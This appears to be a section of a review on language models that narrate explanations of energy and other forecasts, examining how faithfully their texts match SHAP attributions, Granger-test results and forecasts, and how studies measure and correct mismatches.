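According to the third bullet point, the model "starts from a baseline of 177.37 kWh" and adjusts it for each input. This describes SHAP's arithmetic. XGBoost makes the forecast by adding up the outputs of its trees, each of which can combine several inputs, and never calculates a separate contribution for each input. The difference may not matter to a householder, but an engineer could mistake the sentence for a description of how XGBoost works.

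The last three bullet points are about reliability. GPT-4o quotes the error scores correctly but calls them "past" errors. They come from test weeks that run to November 2010, and most of those weeks had not yet happened when a user would have needed this forecast. The R² of 0.69 is also weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because much of the variation in a household's consumption is the difference between winter and summer. A model can get a good R² by predicting the season correctly while still getting many individual weeks wrong.

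GPT-4o then advises that "you can reasonably trust the prediction" and suggests a margin of ±25 kWh, which gives a range of roughly 150 to 200 kWh. The household used 208.20 kWh, 32.76 kWh more than forecast.

One miss does not prove that the margin was badly chosen. The margin is the root mean squared error, and if the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, about a third of weeks would fall outside it. Over the whole test set, XGBoost missed by 15% or more in 19 of 60 weeks. The advice is at fault because it gives a margin without any indication of how often consumption falls outside it. The narrator also never received three other forecasters' predictions for this week, which were a warning sign. *From XAI to Stories*, an earlier paper from the same group, reports these predictions, which ranged from 164.1 to 262.3 kWh.

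### Four kinds of claim

The sentences in this short text differ in what it would take to check them:

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Restated number | Lag 6 contributed −13.5 kWh | The figures in the prompt |
| Direction | The season raised the forecast "slightly" | The signs and sizes of the attributions, plus a rule for words such as "slightly" |
| Cause | Decreases in usage lowered the forecast | New runs of the forecaster with changed inputs or, for claims about the household, evidence about the household |
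| Confidence | Consumption will be within 25 kWh of the forecast | Errors from earlier weeks, and the share of them inside the margin |

A program can check restated numbers and most claims about direction without any knowledge of electricity. Words about size, such as "slight", are harder to check because somebody has to decide in advance what they mean. One possible rule is to use "slight" only for inputs that contribute less than, say, a tenth of the total, ignoring signs.

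Even if lag 1 lowered the forecast, a higher lag 1 would not necessarily have raised it. Readers can easily miss this and mistake direction for cause. To test the effect, someone would have to raise lag 1, keep the other inputs fixed and run XGBoost again. The result would describe only the forecaster, and the household might behave differently.

Claims about causes in the world need evidence from outside the forecaster. One of Nanduri and colleagues' two building-energy models relies most on building type, and the other on floor area. They conclude that both models are partially correct, since type and size both affect energy use. That conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on what people already know about buildings. A narrator given only the attributions would name a different main cause depending on which model the company had installed.

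Confidence claims are the only ones a user can check afterwards without technical help. The user would have to record the forecast and the meter reading over many weeks and count how often the reading fell within the stated margin.

### An example with attributions missing

The explanation in *From XAI to Stories* that names the previous week's consumption as the main driver is also for a forecast of 175.44 kWh. The error scores match those for 9 November, but the inputs differ. Lag 1 is 163.10 kWh, the week number is 42, there is one holiday, and the base value is 152.00 kWh.

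The figures are probably invented for illustration. Week 42 is not among the three weeks the study explained, and France has no public holiday in mid-October. A model's base value also stays the same from week to week, and this forecaster's is 177.37 kWh.

The example is still flawed as an illustration, because the five attributions it lists (+12.34 for lag 1, −5.21 for lag 2, +3.45 for lag 3, −8.12 for the week of the year and +2.89 for the holiday) take the base value only to 157.35 kWh. If the attributions are to add up to the forecast, lags 4 to 7 must supply the other 18.09 kWh, so at least one of them contributes 4.5 kWh or more. One of them could exceed 12.34 kWh on its own, in which case the previous week's consumption would not be the main driver. The published figures are not enough to tell. The same check on the 9 November text left a gap of less than 1 kWh, so it is a quick way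 to find out whether an explanation has left out something important.

The text also gives reasons that are not in the data: autumn weather may reduce the need for heating or cooling, and people often spend more time at home on holidays. The forecaster has no input for temperature or for who is at home, so these remarks come from the language model's general knowledge. They may well be true of French households, but the model could just as easily have used general knowledge to explain an effect with the opposite sign.

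According to another sentence in the text, the forecasting model expects high recent usage to continue. A single positive attribution cannot establish this, because it is a claim about how the model's forecast changes with lag 1. In the real table for 9 November, a higher lag 1 value had a negative attribution.

Some prompts encourage additions of this kind. One strategy in *From XAI to Stories* gives the narrator sample answers to imitate. In a sample about supermarket sales, a tiny seasonal contribution in the weeks before Christmas "hints demand hasn't peaked yet", which is an inference from the calendar. Nanduri and colleagues use a fixed prompt to ask for "concerning patterns or biases" whether or not the attributions reveal any, and a narrator that follows it will usually report something.

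### A solar narrator trained on templates

Researchers can also train a language model on finished explanations instead of giving it instructions. In *Explaining solar forecasts with generative AI*, Siddiqa, Rana and colleagues (2025) built SolarTrans, a transformer that predicts the output of individual inverters at two Indian solar plants over the next two hours. They fine-tuned Flan-T5, a small language model from Google, to explain the forecasts. Flan-T5 receives the latest irradiance, air temperature and panel temperature, the forecast hours, and the predicted power, but no attributions.

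The training texts came from rules that each add a statement when a condition holds, such as high irradiance, a certain temperature range or a rising forecast. Flan-T5 then learned to produce similar texts from the same information. The test compared its output on 100 cases with reference texts that also came from the rules. Flan-T5 scored 0.79 on ROUGE-1, which measures how many of a reference text's words also occur in the generated one.

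The score therefore measures how closely Flan-T5 imitates the rules, and Siddiqa and colleagues describe the metrics as showing whether the texts are faithful to templates. Even as a measure of imitation, the score can miss serious errors. If the reference is "High irradiance will increase power output this morning" and the narrator writes "decrease" instead of "increase", seven of the eight words still match. That gives a score of 0.875, which is above the reported average.

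A perfect score would not show that the explanation is faithful to SolarTrans either, because the rules don't use any information from inside the forecaster. Siddiqa and colleagues separately ran SHAP on SolarTrans and found that, among the historical inputs, the day and the hour ranked highest, ahead of panel temperature and irradiance. An explanation that attributes the forecast to strong sunshine leaves out the inputs that mattered most by this measure. However, the hour and irradiance carry overlapping information, so SHAP may have attributed some of irradiance's influence to the hour.

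The day is harder to excuse in this way. The data cover only 34 days, so the day and month together identify a single date. Siddiqa and colleagues also cut the data into overlapping stretches and assigned these at random to training and testing. Most test stretches would then have close neighbours in the training data, so SolarTrans may partly have memorised how much power the plants produced on each date. If so, a faithful explanation would have to mention it, and could not derive it from rules about sunshine or temperature.

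An engineer can read and correct the rules, which also keep the reference texts consistent with basic physics, for example by ruling out high output at night. An operator could get the same benefits by showing the rule-based text directly. Siddiqa and colleagues expect Flan-T5 to generalise beyond its training examples, but ROUGE penalises any departure from the template's wording, so the test cannot measure whether a departure was an improvement.

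### Causes from Granger tests

In *InsightBuild*, Guha Neogi, Mohammadshirazi and Ramnath (2025) tried to give the language model information about causes. Their system explains past spikes in a building's energy use and involves no forecast, so its claims are about the building itself.

For each spike, the system takes the preceding 24 hours of hourly sensor readings, or 6 hours of readings at 15-minute intervals, and runs a Granger test on every ordered pair of variables. To test whether occupancy affects energy use, for example, it predicts energy use from the last three values of energy use, then predicts it again with the last three values of occupancy added. If the prediction improves significantly, the system records a link from occupancy to energy use. It removes some links that an indirect path could explain, ranks the rest by the strength of the test result (the F-statistic), and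 keeps the top three. It lists their names under the heading "CAUSES", with an arrow showing whether each rose or fell, and gives the list to a fine-tuned version of LLaMA 2, Meta's language model.

In the worked example, energy use in a Google office building rose by 35% at 2 pm on 15 April 2019. The tests linked the rise to occupancy in one zone (F-statistic 9.7), that zone's temperature (7.4) and chilled-water flow (5.8). Occupancy had risen by 40%, but the water flow had not changed, so the prompt listed only occupancy and temperature. The narrator wrote that an influx of people had raised the temperature and that the chiller "ran at higher capacity" as a result.

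Neither step in this chain was in the prompt. A chiller can work harder at a constant flow if the water comes back warmer, so the statement may be true, but the one cooling measurement in the example does not support it. The link from people to temperature is doubtful for another reason. If occupancy affects temperature and temperature affects energy use, the system should delete the direct link from occupancy to energy use unless that link's F-statistic is more than 1.5 times that of the indirect path. The direct link survived with an F-statistic of 9.7, so the indirect path, which is central to the narrator's explanation, either did not pass the tests or scored below about 6.5.

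The heading "CAUSES" is a more serious problem, because a Granger test establishes only that one series helps to predict another. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *One Thing Leads to Another*, contrast this with the definition now usual in causality research, under which X causes Y if changing X would change Y. They add that Granger causality itself requires the past of X to improve the prediction of Y, and to still do so after accounting for every other available signal. InsightBuild tests variables in pairs, which covers only the first condition, and its pruning rule is a rough substitute for the second.

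Several things can produce a link without a cause:

- **A common cause that nobody measured.** If afternoon sun warms one zone early and raises the cooling load of the whole building later, the zone's temperature will help to predict energy use even if it has little effect on it. *VARX Granger Analysis* (2024) warns against treating Granger links as serious evidence of causes unless there is a well-justified causal model beforehand.
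- **Slow sampling.** People can affect a cooling system within minutes. In hourly data, cause and effect may then fall in the same reading, where a test based on earlier values cannot separate them.
- **Reverse prediction.** Butler and colleagues describe a pair of equations in which X drives Y and Y never affects X. Because Y carries a trace of X, the test reports a link from Y to X as well.
- **Chance.** A window of 24 readings leaves about 21 usable rows for estimating six coefficients. Among 20 unrelated variables there are 380 ordered pairs, so a 5% significance threshold would yield about 19 false links before pruning.

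*Nonlinear Permuted Granger Causality* (2023) recommends the more modest use of finding predictive relationships that deserve further study. In a building, that study can mean changing something and watching the result. *GRID* (2025), another system for finding causes in buildings, schedules such interventions and reports little disruption to operations in most scenarios. A facility manager could do the same on a small scale by changing a setpoint on a few comparable afternoons.

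Despite these weaknesses, the tests helped. On 200 spikes from the Google buildings, InsightBuild's top cause matched the experts' label in 84.7% of cases, compared with 61.3% for a language model without the tests. The experts judged the causes from maintenance logs and other records, not from interventions, so this is evidence that the system agrees with experts, who may share some of its errors.

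Guha Neogi and colleagues also tested the two parts of the system separately. The top-ranked cause alone, without the narrator's prose, was right 82.0% of the time. The full system scored slightly higher, so if both figures come from the same 200 spikes, the narrator sometimes correctly named a cause other than the top-ranked one. That helps the manager but makes the text a less faithful report of the tests. When the researchers gave the narrator three randomly chosen variables, it was still right 65.3% of the time, so either there were few variables to choose from or the narrator guessed well from general knowledge.

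Facility managers rated the bare but mostly correct names at 2.1 out of 5, and the fluent explanations of randomly chosen variables at 3.0.

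## Measuring and correcting mismatches between the text and the attributions

Checking the explanation for 9 November meant comparing six bullet points with a table of nine attributions. An energy company that explains every household's forecast every week can't do that by hand, so it needs a program to compare each text with its numbers. Early work on narrators did not include this check. Zeng and Zhu (2024), in *Enhancing the Interpretability of SHAP Values Using Large Language Models*, wrote that their generated explanations keep the accuracy of the SHAP values, but they did not measure whether this was true.

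Asking readers to rate accuracy works badly. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, by Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 20 people, some of them AI experts, rated answers about credit and diabetes predictions. On a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance, agreement about factual correctness was 0.02 for experts and 0.04 for lay readers, even among the three most consistent raters in each group. Agreement about whether an answer fitted the conversation was much higher, at 0.47 and 0.49. Experts also rated the language model's answers as less accurate than those from fixed templates, while lay readers rated them as more accurate.

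### From text to table

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, introduced the method that later studies use:

1. The narrator writes an explanation from the SHAP table.
2. A second language model, the extractor, reads the explanation without seeing the SHAP values. It also receives the names and descriptions of the inputs. For each input that the text mentions, it records the rank (how important the text makes the input), the direction of the effect, and the input's value. If the text gives no exact value, the extractor leaves that entry blank.
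3. A simple program compares the entries with the SHAP table.

The shares of correct entries are called rank accuracy, sign accuracy and value accuracy. Suppose a narrator had written this about the 9 November forecast: "The time of year raises the forecast most. Last week's consumption of 148.7 kWh lowers it, followed by the 162.3 kWh used six weeks ago. Consumption two weeks ago also lowers it a little." The comparison would look like this:

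| Input | Extracted from the text | SHAP table and input data | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of year | 1st, raises, no value | 1st, raises, 46 | None |
| Lag 1 | 2nd, lowers, 148.7 | 3rd, lowers, 184.7 | Rank, value |
| Lag 6 | 3rd, lowers, 162.3 | 2nd, lowers, 162.3 | Rank |
| Lag 2 | 4th, lowers, no value | 4th, raises, 216.4 | Sign |

Rank accuracy is 50% and sign accuracy is 75%. Swapping two inputs counts as two rank errors, so rank accuracy falls quickly even when the text names the right inputs. The swap hardly matters here, because the attributions of lags 1 and 6 differ by less than 2 kWh. The sign error is more serious, although it lowers sign accuracy by only 25 points, while the swap lowers rank accuracy by 50.

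### Scoring a value that the text leaves out

The value accuracy of this text depends on how the formula treats the two blanks. Let n be the number of inputs the extractor lists, u the number with no stated value, and c the number of correct values. The two formulas in use are equivalent to

$$A_{\text{omit}} = \frac{c}{n-u} \qquad\text{and}\qquad A_{\text{credit}} = \frac{c+u}{n}$$

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, by Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, follows Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues in using the first formula, which leaves out unstated values. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, by He and Martens, uses the second, which counts them as correct. The text above states two values, one of them correctly, so it scores 1/2 = 50% by the first formula and (1 + 2)/4 = 75% by the second.

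The second score can never be lower, because

$$1 - A_{\text{credit}} = \left(1 - \frac{u}{n}\right)\left(1 - A_{\text{omit}}\right)$$

If a narrator leaves out half the values, counting the omitted values as correct halves the error rate compared with counting only the stated ones. A text with no values scores 100% if omissions count as correct and has no score if they are excluded.

One reason to give credit for leaving out a figure is that a readable explanation may simply say that consumption was "high". But value accuracies from the two studies are not comparable. The second formula is also awkward for a system that corrects its own texts, because deleting a wrong number raises the score as much as correcting it.

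Van den Bulck and colleagues require a stated value to match the data exactly. This suits categories and whole numbers, but a check on energy data would need to allow for rounding, or it would mark "185 kWh" as wrong when the input is 184.727.

### How well the extractor reads

These scores are reliable only if the extraction is accurate. To test GPT-4o as an extractor, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues shuffled the SHAP values among the inputs before generating 60 explanations, and the extraction exposed errors in all 60. They also wrote 60 explanations themselves from unaltered tables. The check flagged eight of these, seven of which did contain a mistake or an ambiguous statement.

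The perfect result on the shuffled tables is weaker evidence than it seems, because shuffling usually puts several errors into a text and the extractor needed to find only one of them. A single reversed sign in an otherwise correct explanation is harder to catch and more likely in practice.

Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. The other six contained three wrong values, one wrong sign, one wrong choice of the top three inputs and one missed probability. Each text covered three main inputs, so the extractor got about one sign in 300 wrong. It came from a company whose models had written none of the texts, which guards against bias towards text from its own model family.

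Ranks are harder to extract than signs. In an example from He and Martens, an explanation of a football prediction says one factor "slightly" improved the team's odds and another gave a "minor" boost, so the reader can't tell which mattered more. When they ran five language models repeatedly as extractors on the same 100 texts, measured rank accuracy ranged from 84.7% to 92.2%, while sign accuracy stayed between 94.0% and 96.5%. A difference of a few points in rank accuracy between two narrators may therefore come from the extractor.

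### Narrators change signs that look wrong

In the most informative experiment of the 2024 study, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues took SHAP tables for predictions about football awards, credit risk and student results, reversed every sign and the order of importance, and gave the altered tables to four narrators. A narrator that reported its table faithfully would have repeated absurd claims, such as that scoring five goals made a team less likely to win the man-of-the-match award.

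With unaltered tables, the four narrators got at most 4% of signs wrong. With altered tables, they restored the original sign in 15% to 31% of cases, depending on the narrator. They had never seen the original signs, so they must have inferred them from general knowledge. In the student data, they most often changed the sign for the number of classes a student had previously failed. It is especially hard to invent a reason why more failed classes would be better.

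This is good evidence that a narrator's expectations can override the table, but a poor guide to how often that happens in practice. Reversing every sign makes most of a table look strange, while a real table may contain only one or two surprises.

The same study tried to detect bad reasons automatically. The extractor also copied any general claim the narrator used to explain an effect, such as that scoring goals helps a player stand out. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues then measured each claim's perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns a sentence a lower probability. When they made 47 of these claims less reasonable by hand, perplexity rose for all but five. When narrators invented reasons to fit the altered tables, it did not rise consistently, and for two of the four narrators it fell. The narrators had produced sensible-sounding reasons for false effects. Ichmoukhamedov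 and Martens tried the measure again, found it uninformative and dropped it.

### Plausible falsehoods in five narrators

Van den Bulck and colleagues looked for the same behaviour with real SHAP tables. They used four data sets, none about energy: German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and law school applicants. From each they took 100 people for whom a model's prediction led to an unfavourable decision, such as a refused loan. Five narrators explained each decision in at most 250 words, covering the three inputs with the largest attributions. The averages over the four data sets were:

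| Narrator | Value accuracy (%) | Sign accuracy (%) | Rank accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 98.9 | 98.6 | 92.4 |
| gpt-4.1 | 99.8 | 94.4 | 90.6 |
| mistral-large-2512 | 95.0 | 89.7 | 80.5 |
| ministral-14b | 92.9 | 76.2 | 72.8 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 95.5 | 71.2 | 72.5 |

All five models copied values fairly well and differed mainly in how they reported effects. The more expensive models were generally more accurate. claude-sonnet-4-6 cost 25 times as much per output token as gpt-4o-mini, a difference that would matter to a company generating millions of explanations.

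In 86% of the sign errors, the narrator presented a favourable input, one that had made the unfavourable decision less likely, as a reason for that decision. These errors are plausible because a refused applicant expects to read reasons for refusal. The two small models, ministral-14b and gpt-4o-mini, described 51% to 59% of favourable inputs this way, compared with 3% for claude-sonnet-4-6.

Average sign accuracy therefore does not show where the errors are. A narrator can score above 70% and still be wrong about most of the inputs that count against the outcome. The average also depends on how many such inputs the data contain. Gpt-4o-mini averaged 89.2% on the law school data and 60.5% on the loan data, where several favourable inputs sound bad, such as having no checking account or a credit history labelled "critical". The scoring is also lenient in that it skips the sign of any input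 that the text leaves out of its three main reasons.

Van den Bulck and colleagues read the faulty texts and identified two causes. The first is that the narrator's prior expectations override the table. Among the Saudi employees, one to five years' work experience always counted in a person's favour, but gpt-4o-mini wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, with the explanation that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. The 2024 study supports this account, because the researchers created such a conflict themselves by altering the tables.

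The second cause is that sometimes nothing in the table supports the decision. The student model assigned remedial classes to anyone with at least a 10% predicted chance of failing, so it could flag students whose main inputs all pointed towards passing. This happened in a third of the student cases. Two narrators presented these students' strengths as risks, for example by telling students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past".

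Sometimes gpt-4o-mini misreported the input instead of the sign. It told some employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few, and suggested that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role. The stated value and the reason were both wrong, even though they were consistent with each other and with the decision.

Errors of this kind affected women more than men in the Saudi sample. gpt-4o-mini got the direction of the most important input right for 37% of women and 70% of men, because 53% of the women had one to five years' experience, compared with 26% of the men. When the researchers relabelled young employees as older, the accuracy for that group barely changed, so the data values were responsible, not the label.

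### How the same errors could arise in energy

The first cause of mismatches can arise with energy tables because they contain surprising attributions. In the table for 9 November, five of the seven lags had the opposite sign to the one a reader would expect. A narrator that defaults to linking high recent consumption with a high forecast could reverse any of those five signs, and a householder would have no reason to suspect an error.

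GPT-4o's phrase "decreases in recent usage" may be a milder version of what gpt-4o-mini did with the job offers, where it changed the description of the input to fit the effect. The phrase makes a negative attribution look natural, because most people expect falling consumption to lower a forecast. But the phrase was literally true, and one text is not enough to tell whether GPT-4o fitted the description to the effect.

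People also have expectations about how other inputs affect energy use. *Electricity Consumption Forecasting* (2026), which covers two university campuses, narrows 47 candidate inputs to 11, including one that marks the COVID-19 period. Most people would expect an empty campus to use less power. If that input ever raised a forecast, perhaps because of how SHAP divides credit among correlated inputs, a language model explaining the forecast would be similarly prone to say that the input lowered it.

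The second cause is less likely for a plain forecast than for an alert. SHAP attributions sum to the difference between the forecast and the base value, so a forecast well above the base value must have some inputs pushing it up. But suppose a utility warns households whenever the weekly forecast exceeds 150 kWh, and this household's forecast is 160 kWh against a base value of 177 kWh. The main attributions could all be negative, and a narrator asked to explain the warning would have to report this or invent a reason for high consumption.

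All of this is inference, because nobody has measured sign accuracy for an energy narrator on counterintuitive attributions. The nearest evidence is mildly reassuring. When Lukassen and colleagues falsified past consumption, their narrators reported the resulting attributions faithfully. However, the example of low winter consumption lowering a forecast fits what a reader would expect, so it doesn't show whether the narrators would keep a surprising sign. Researchers could test this directly with little effort by reversing the signs in the SHAP tables for the household's 60 test weeks and counting how often each narrator changes them back. They could also use the real tables to compare sign accuracy for lags with expected and unexpected signs.

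### Correcting the text by feedback

Once a program can list the errors in a text, it can send the list back to the narrator. He and Martens built five versions of such a system and tested each with five language models. They started from 100 explanations that an older DeepSeek model had written for predictions about students, football awards, credit, diabetes and strokes. They chose the worst of that model's four runs to leave room for improvement, and about 30 of the 100 explanations contained at least one error.

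In the simplest version, the extractor lists each text's claims and a rule compares them with the SHAP table. The narrator receives only the name of the faulty input and the type of error, for example that "savings" has an error in its value. The narrator then rewrites the text, and the cycle repeats until the text passes or reaches the maximum number of rounds. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of unfaithful texts fell from 30 to 6 after one rewrite and to 3 after two. Sign accuracy rose from 95.8% to 100%, and rank accuracy from 90.5% to 99.0%.

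A second version adds a critic that looks up the right answer and tells the narrator what to change. A third adds another critic, which looks for abrupt transitions and awkward structure. The table shows how many of the 100 texts remained unfaithful after two rewrites, using the variant in which a rule and not a language model writes the corrections:

| Language model | Type of error only | With corrections | With corrections and a coherence critic |
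|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 7 | 24 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 5 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 12 | 35 |

The three weaker performers in the first column did better when given the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 could already get it from the SHAP table in their prompt, and precise instructions sometimes hindered them. In one student's explanation, the inputs were already in the right order, but the text introduced the least important one with "most critically". The extractor correctly reported a rank error, but the critic could only recommend moving sentences, so the narrator left the text unchanged, including the misleading phrase.

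With rule-written corrections, the coherence critic lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's rank accuracy on four of the five data sets, and the average fell from 90.5% to 87.8%. When a language model summarised the corrections, the average was lower still, at 86.0%, though accuracy fell on only three data sets. The critic often suggested changes that make prose smoother but break the order of importance, such as putting all the positive factors together. It sometimes suggested reversing an effect to fit common sense, which reintroduces the plausible falsehoods that the rest of the system is meant to remove.

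Part of the decline may come from extra rewriting. Without the coherence critic, rewriting stopped as soon as a text passed the check. With it, all 100 texts went through every round, including the 70 or so that were already faithful, and each rewrite could introduce an error. A fairer comparison would use the same stopping rule in both versions. In practice, a company could edit for style first and check the numbers last.

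The improvements may also be overstated, because the same language model wrote the revisions and extracted the claims used to score them. A text could pass because it had become correct or because the extractor had missed an error. He and Martens did not check for missed errors, relying instead on the perfect detection rate from the shuffled tables in the 2024 study. They did find many false alarms, and to reduce them they had five language models extract the claims and vote. Voting left Claude Sonnet 4.5's simplest system with one unfaithful text, but it worsened DeepSeek's results in several versions because DeepSeek was the best extractor and the others could outvote it.

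Most models stopped improving after two rewrites, and the extractor caused most of the errors still reported after nine. Longer explanations were harder to get right. When the texts covered eight inputs instead of four, rank accuracy measured with Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 75.0% and rose to 93.9% after two rounds of correction. Energy forecasters can have far more than eight inputs, so an energy narrator will do better if it covers only a few of them or reports them in groups.

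All three studies come from the University of Antwerp, share much of their prompt design, and have two data sets in common. Many language models have shown the tendency to change surprising signs, but a test by another group on other kinds of data would strengthen the evidence.

### What a perfect score leaves unchecked

The published explanation for 9 November calls the largest effect in the table slight, yet it would probably still score 100% for rank and sign on the three inputs it names, because the extractor records only whether an effect is positive or negative. The method covers only the restated numbers and the direction of effects in that text, not the size of effects or any other kind of claim.

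Checks of rank, sign and value do not catch unsupported claims about causes. In He and Martens's study, one narrative described a student whose lack of absences had lowered the predicted chance of passing. It said that perfect attendance "may signal other unmeasured factors". The coherence critic proposed stating as fact that the model associates zero absences with such factors. The SHAP table supports neither version, and rank, sign and value are the same in both. Correcting a sign can also create such claims, because the narrator then has to explain a counterintuitive effect.

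The scores do not cover statements of confidence either. One explanation in *From XAI to Stories* includes the claim, based on the forecaster's average error, that consumption "could reasonably fall between 150-200 kWh". Rank, sign and value accuracy would be the same if the range were 170 to 180 kWh. An energy company could add a field for the stated range and have a program calculate how often past consumption fell within a margin of that width. Van den Bulck and colleagues already extract one extra number, the predicted probability, and compare it with the model's output.

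All three studies also assume the SHAP table is correct. If the table attributes influence to lag 2 when the forecaster uses only lag 1, a text that repeats the mistake gets a perfect score. Feedback would make this worse, because if the narrator left lag 2 out or played it down, the system would flag an error and trigger rewrites until the text matched the table.

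## Explanations written without access to the model, and the prediction test

When a narrator receives only the history of a series and the forecast, a tester has no attributions to check its text against. So researchers have instead tested whether the text helps a reader predict what the forecaster does.

### Two forecasters, one explanation

Suppose two models forecast a town's load for 3 pm tomorrow, a Tuesday. The first uses only temperature and computes 600 MW plus 10 MW for each degree Celsius. The second repeats the load from the same hour a week earlier. Tomorrow's expected temperature is 30 °C and the load at 3 pm last Tuesday was 900 MW, so both models forecast 900 MW.

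The narrator receives identical material in both cases. If it writes that hot weather is keeping demand high, it is right about the temperature model and wrong about the other one, and the reverse is true if it writes that the forecast follows last week's load. The difference matters if the weather service revises tomorrow's temperature to 20 °C, because the temperature model's forecast then falls to 800 MW while the other stays at 900 MW. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss the assumption that identical predictions imply identical reasoning, but it would not justify giving both models the same explanation, because these two models agree only on one day.

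A narrator given a year of forecasts and temperatures could probably work out which model it was describing. If it could rerun the forecaster, it would need only one extra run. A list of the inputs would also be enough here, but not for a model that receives the temperature and ignores it.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that outsiders explain a language model's answers less well than the model itself does. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 language models to classify cases, such as patients with possible heart disease, and to explain their answers. Other language models then used each explanation to predict how the explained model would classify a similar case. A model's own explanation improved these predictions more than one from an outside model that had given the same answer, even when the outside model was stronger. This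 evidence is indirect for energy, because a load-forecasting model cannot write its own explanation, but a language model that explains a forecast without access to the forecasting model is in the same position as the outside model.

Adding evidence about the world does not fix this problem. In *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series*, Mundhra, Sato dos Santos and Benedikt (2026) built a narrator for forecasts of the NASDAQ-100 share index and of freight prices. They extracted the kinds of reasons that analysts had given in past reports, found current data and news for each kind, and passed these to the narrator with the history and the forecast. Every claim is supposed to rest on checkable evidence, but that evidence is about the market, and the system cannot tell whether the forecaster used unemployment figures or news about the Middle East. Mundhra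 and colleagues scored the texts for readability, consistency and persuasiveness, none of which would show whether the forecaster used the evidence cited.

The best reply to the access argument is that many users don't need to know why the model made its forecast. A grid operator may only want to know that tomorrow's peak is higher than last Tuesday's, or that the forecast continues a weekly cycle. A narrator can describe these patterns accurately without access to the model, and a tester can check the description against the data. *TSQueryBench* (2026) provides this kind of check for time-series explanations. Problems arise when an explanation gives a cause. Both models above forecast a load close to last Tuesday's, but only one forecasts a high load because of the heat.

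### Predicting the forecast from the text

The prediction test goes back to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which proposed giving people an input and an explanation and asking them to work out the model's output. The property it measures is simulatability. Aksu and colleagues adapted it to forecasts in *XForecast*. Their first version, direct simulatability, has four steps:

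1. The forecaster makes a forecast from the history of a series.
2. The narrator receives the history and the forecast, and writes an explanation.
3. A reader receives the history and the explanation, but not the forecast, and predicts what the forecast was.
4. A program measures the distance between the reader's prediction and the actual forecast. A smaller distance means a better score.

The reader is trying to match the forecaster, so it does not matter whether the forecast later proved right.

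A text can pass this test by giving away the answer. "The forecast for 3 pm is 900 MW" would earn a perfect score for either load model without giving any reason. Aksu and colleagues told their narrator not to use specific numbers, but words can give away a forecast too. In one of their examples, a series had been falling sharply and the forecaster, a statistical model called ARIMA, predicted a nearly flat line. Without the explanation, a reader continued the fall, with an error of 1.04. With the explanation, which mentioned the "rather flat trajectory in the forecast", the error dropped to 0.04. Aksu and colleagues attribute the flat line to ARIMA's assumption that the data are stationary, meaning roughly that their average and variability do not change over time, but the reader did not need to know this to predict the line.

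Researchers who work on text classification had already met this problem. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, control for it by also showing the reader the explanation alone, without the input. If the reader can name the output from that, the explanation leaks. They then calculate how much explanations improve the reader's accuracy within each group, and take the plain average of the two:

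$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{not leaking}}\right)$$

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 30 points, while the other 20 raise it by 2 points. The ordinary average is 24.4 points, but the adjusted score is 16. Leaking is not a fault in itself, since Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of human-written explanations leak in one of their data sets and 97% in the other. To use the adjustment for forecasts, a tester would have to decide how close a prediction must be to count as correct.

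Another solution is to test the reader on cases other than the ones explained. In *ConSim* (2025), the reader studies examples with explanations and then predicts the model's output for new inputs that come without explanations.

### A new series built from the text

Aksu and colleagues' second version, synthetic simulatability, also moves to a new case, but it keeps the explanation:

1. The forecaster and the narrator produce a forecast and an explanation, as before.
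2. A language model reads the explanation and writes a short program that generates a new series to match it.
3. The forecaster makes a forecast for the new series.
4. The reader receives the new series and the old explanation, and predicts the new forecast.
5. A program measures the distance between the two.

An explanation that only quotes the old forecast is little help in this test, because the new series may have a different scale and different noise. The test can also expose the problem with explanations written without access to the model. If two forecasters agree on the original series but disagree on the new one, the same explanation cannot lead the reader to both forecasts.

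However, the new series may not separate them, because the language model has to write it from the explanation, making both the history and the final steps fit the text. If the text describes a rising cycle, the new series will usually have one, and most forecasters will continue it, so the test favors the explanation.

### What a random forecast reveals

Aksu and colleagues ran both tests on yearly series from a tourism collection and the M1 and M3 forecasting competitions. They chose yearly data because the series are short, and language models forecast long ones less well. The five forecasters were two statistical models (ARIMA and ETS), a recurrent network (DeepAR) and two transformers (PatchTST and Moirai). GPT-4 was the reader.

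For comparison, the reader also predicted without an explanation, with an explanation of a random forecast, and under an instruction to give the same value at every step. The errors below are for DeepAR on the tourism data, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 2:

| What the reader had besides the series | Direct test | Synthetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.455 | 0.487 |
| Explanation of a random forecast | 0.341 | 0.287 |
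| Explanation of the actual forecast | 0.291 | 0.205 |
| Instruction to give a constant value | 1.44 | 2.00 |

Aksu and colleagues conclude that the tests distinguish good explanations from bad ones, because the right explanation gave the lowest error for every forecaster and every collection. But in the direct test for DeepAR, the right explanation reduced the error by 0.164, and an explanation of a random forecast reduced it by 0.114, about 70% as much. Across the 15 combinations of forecaster and collection, this share ranged from 43% to 92% and averaged about two thirds.

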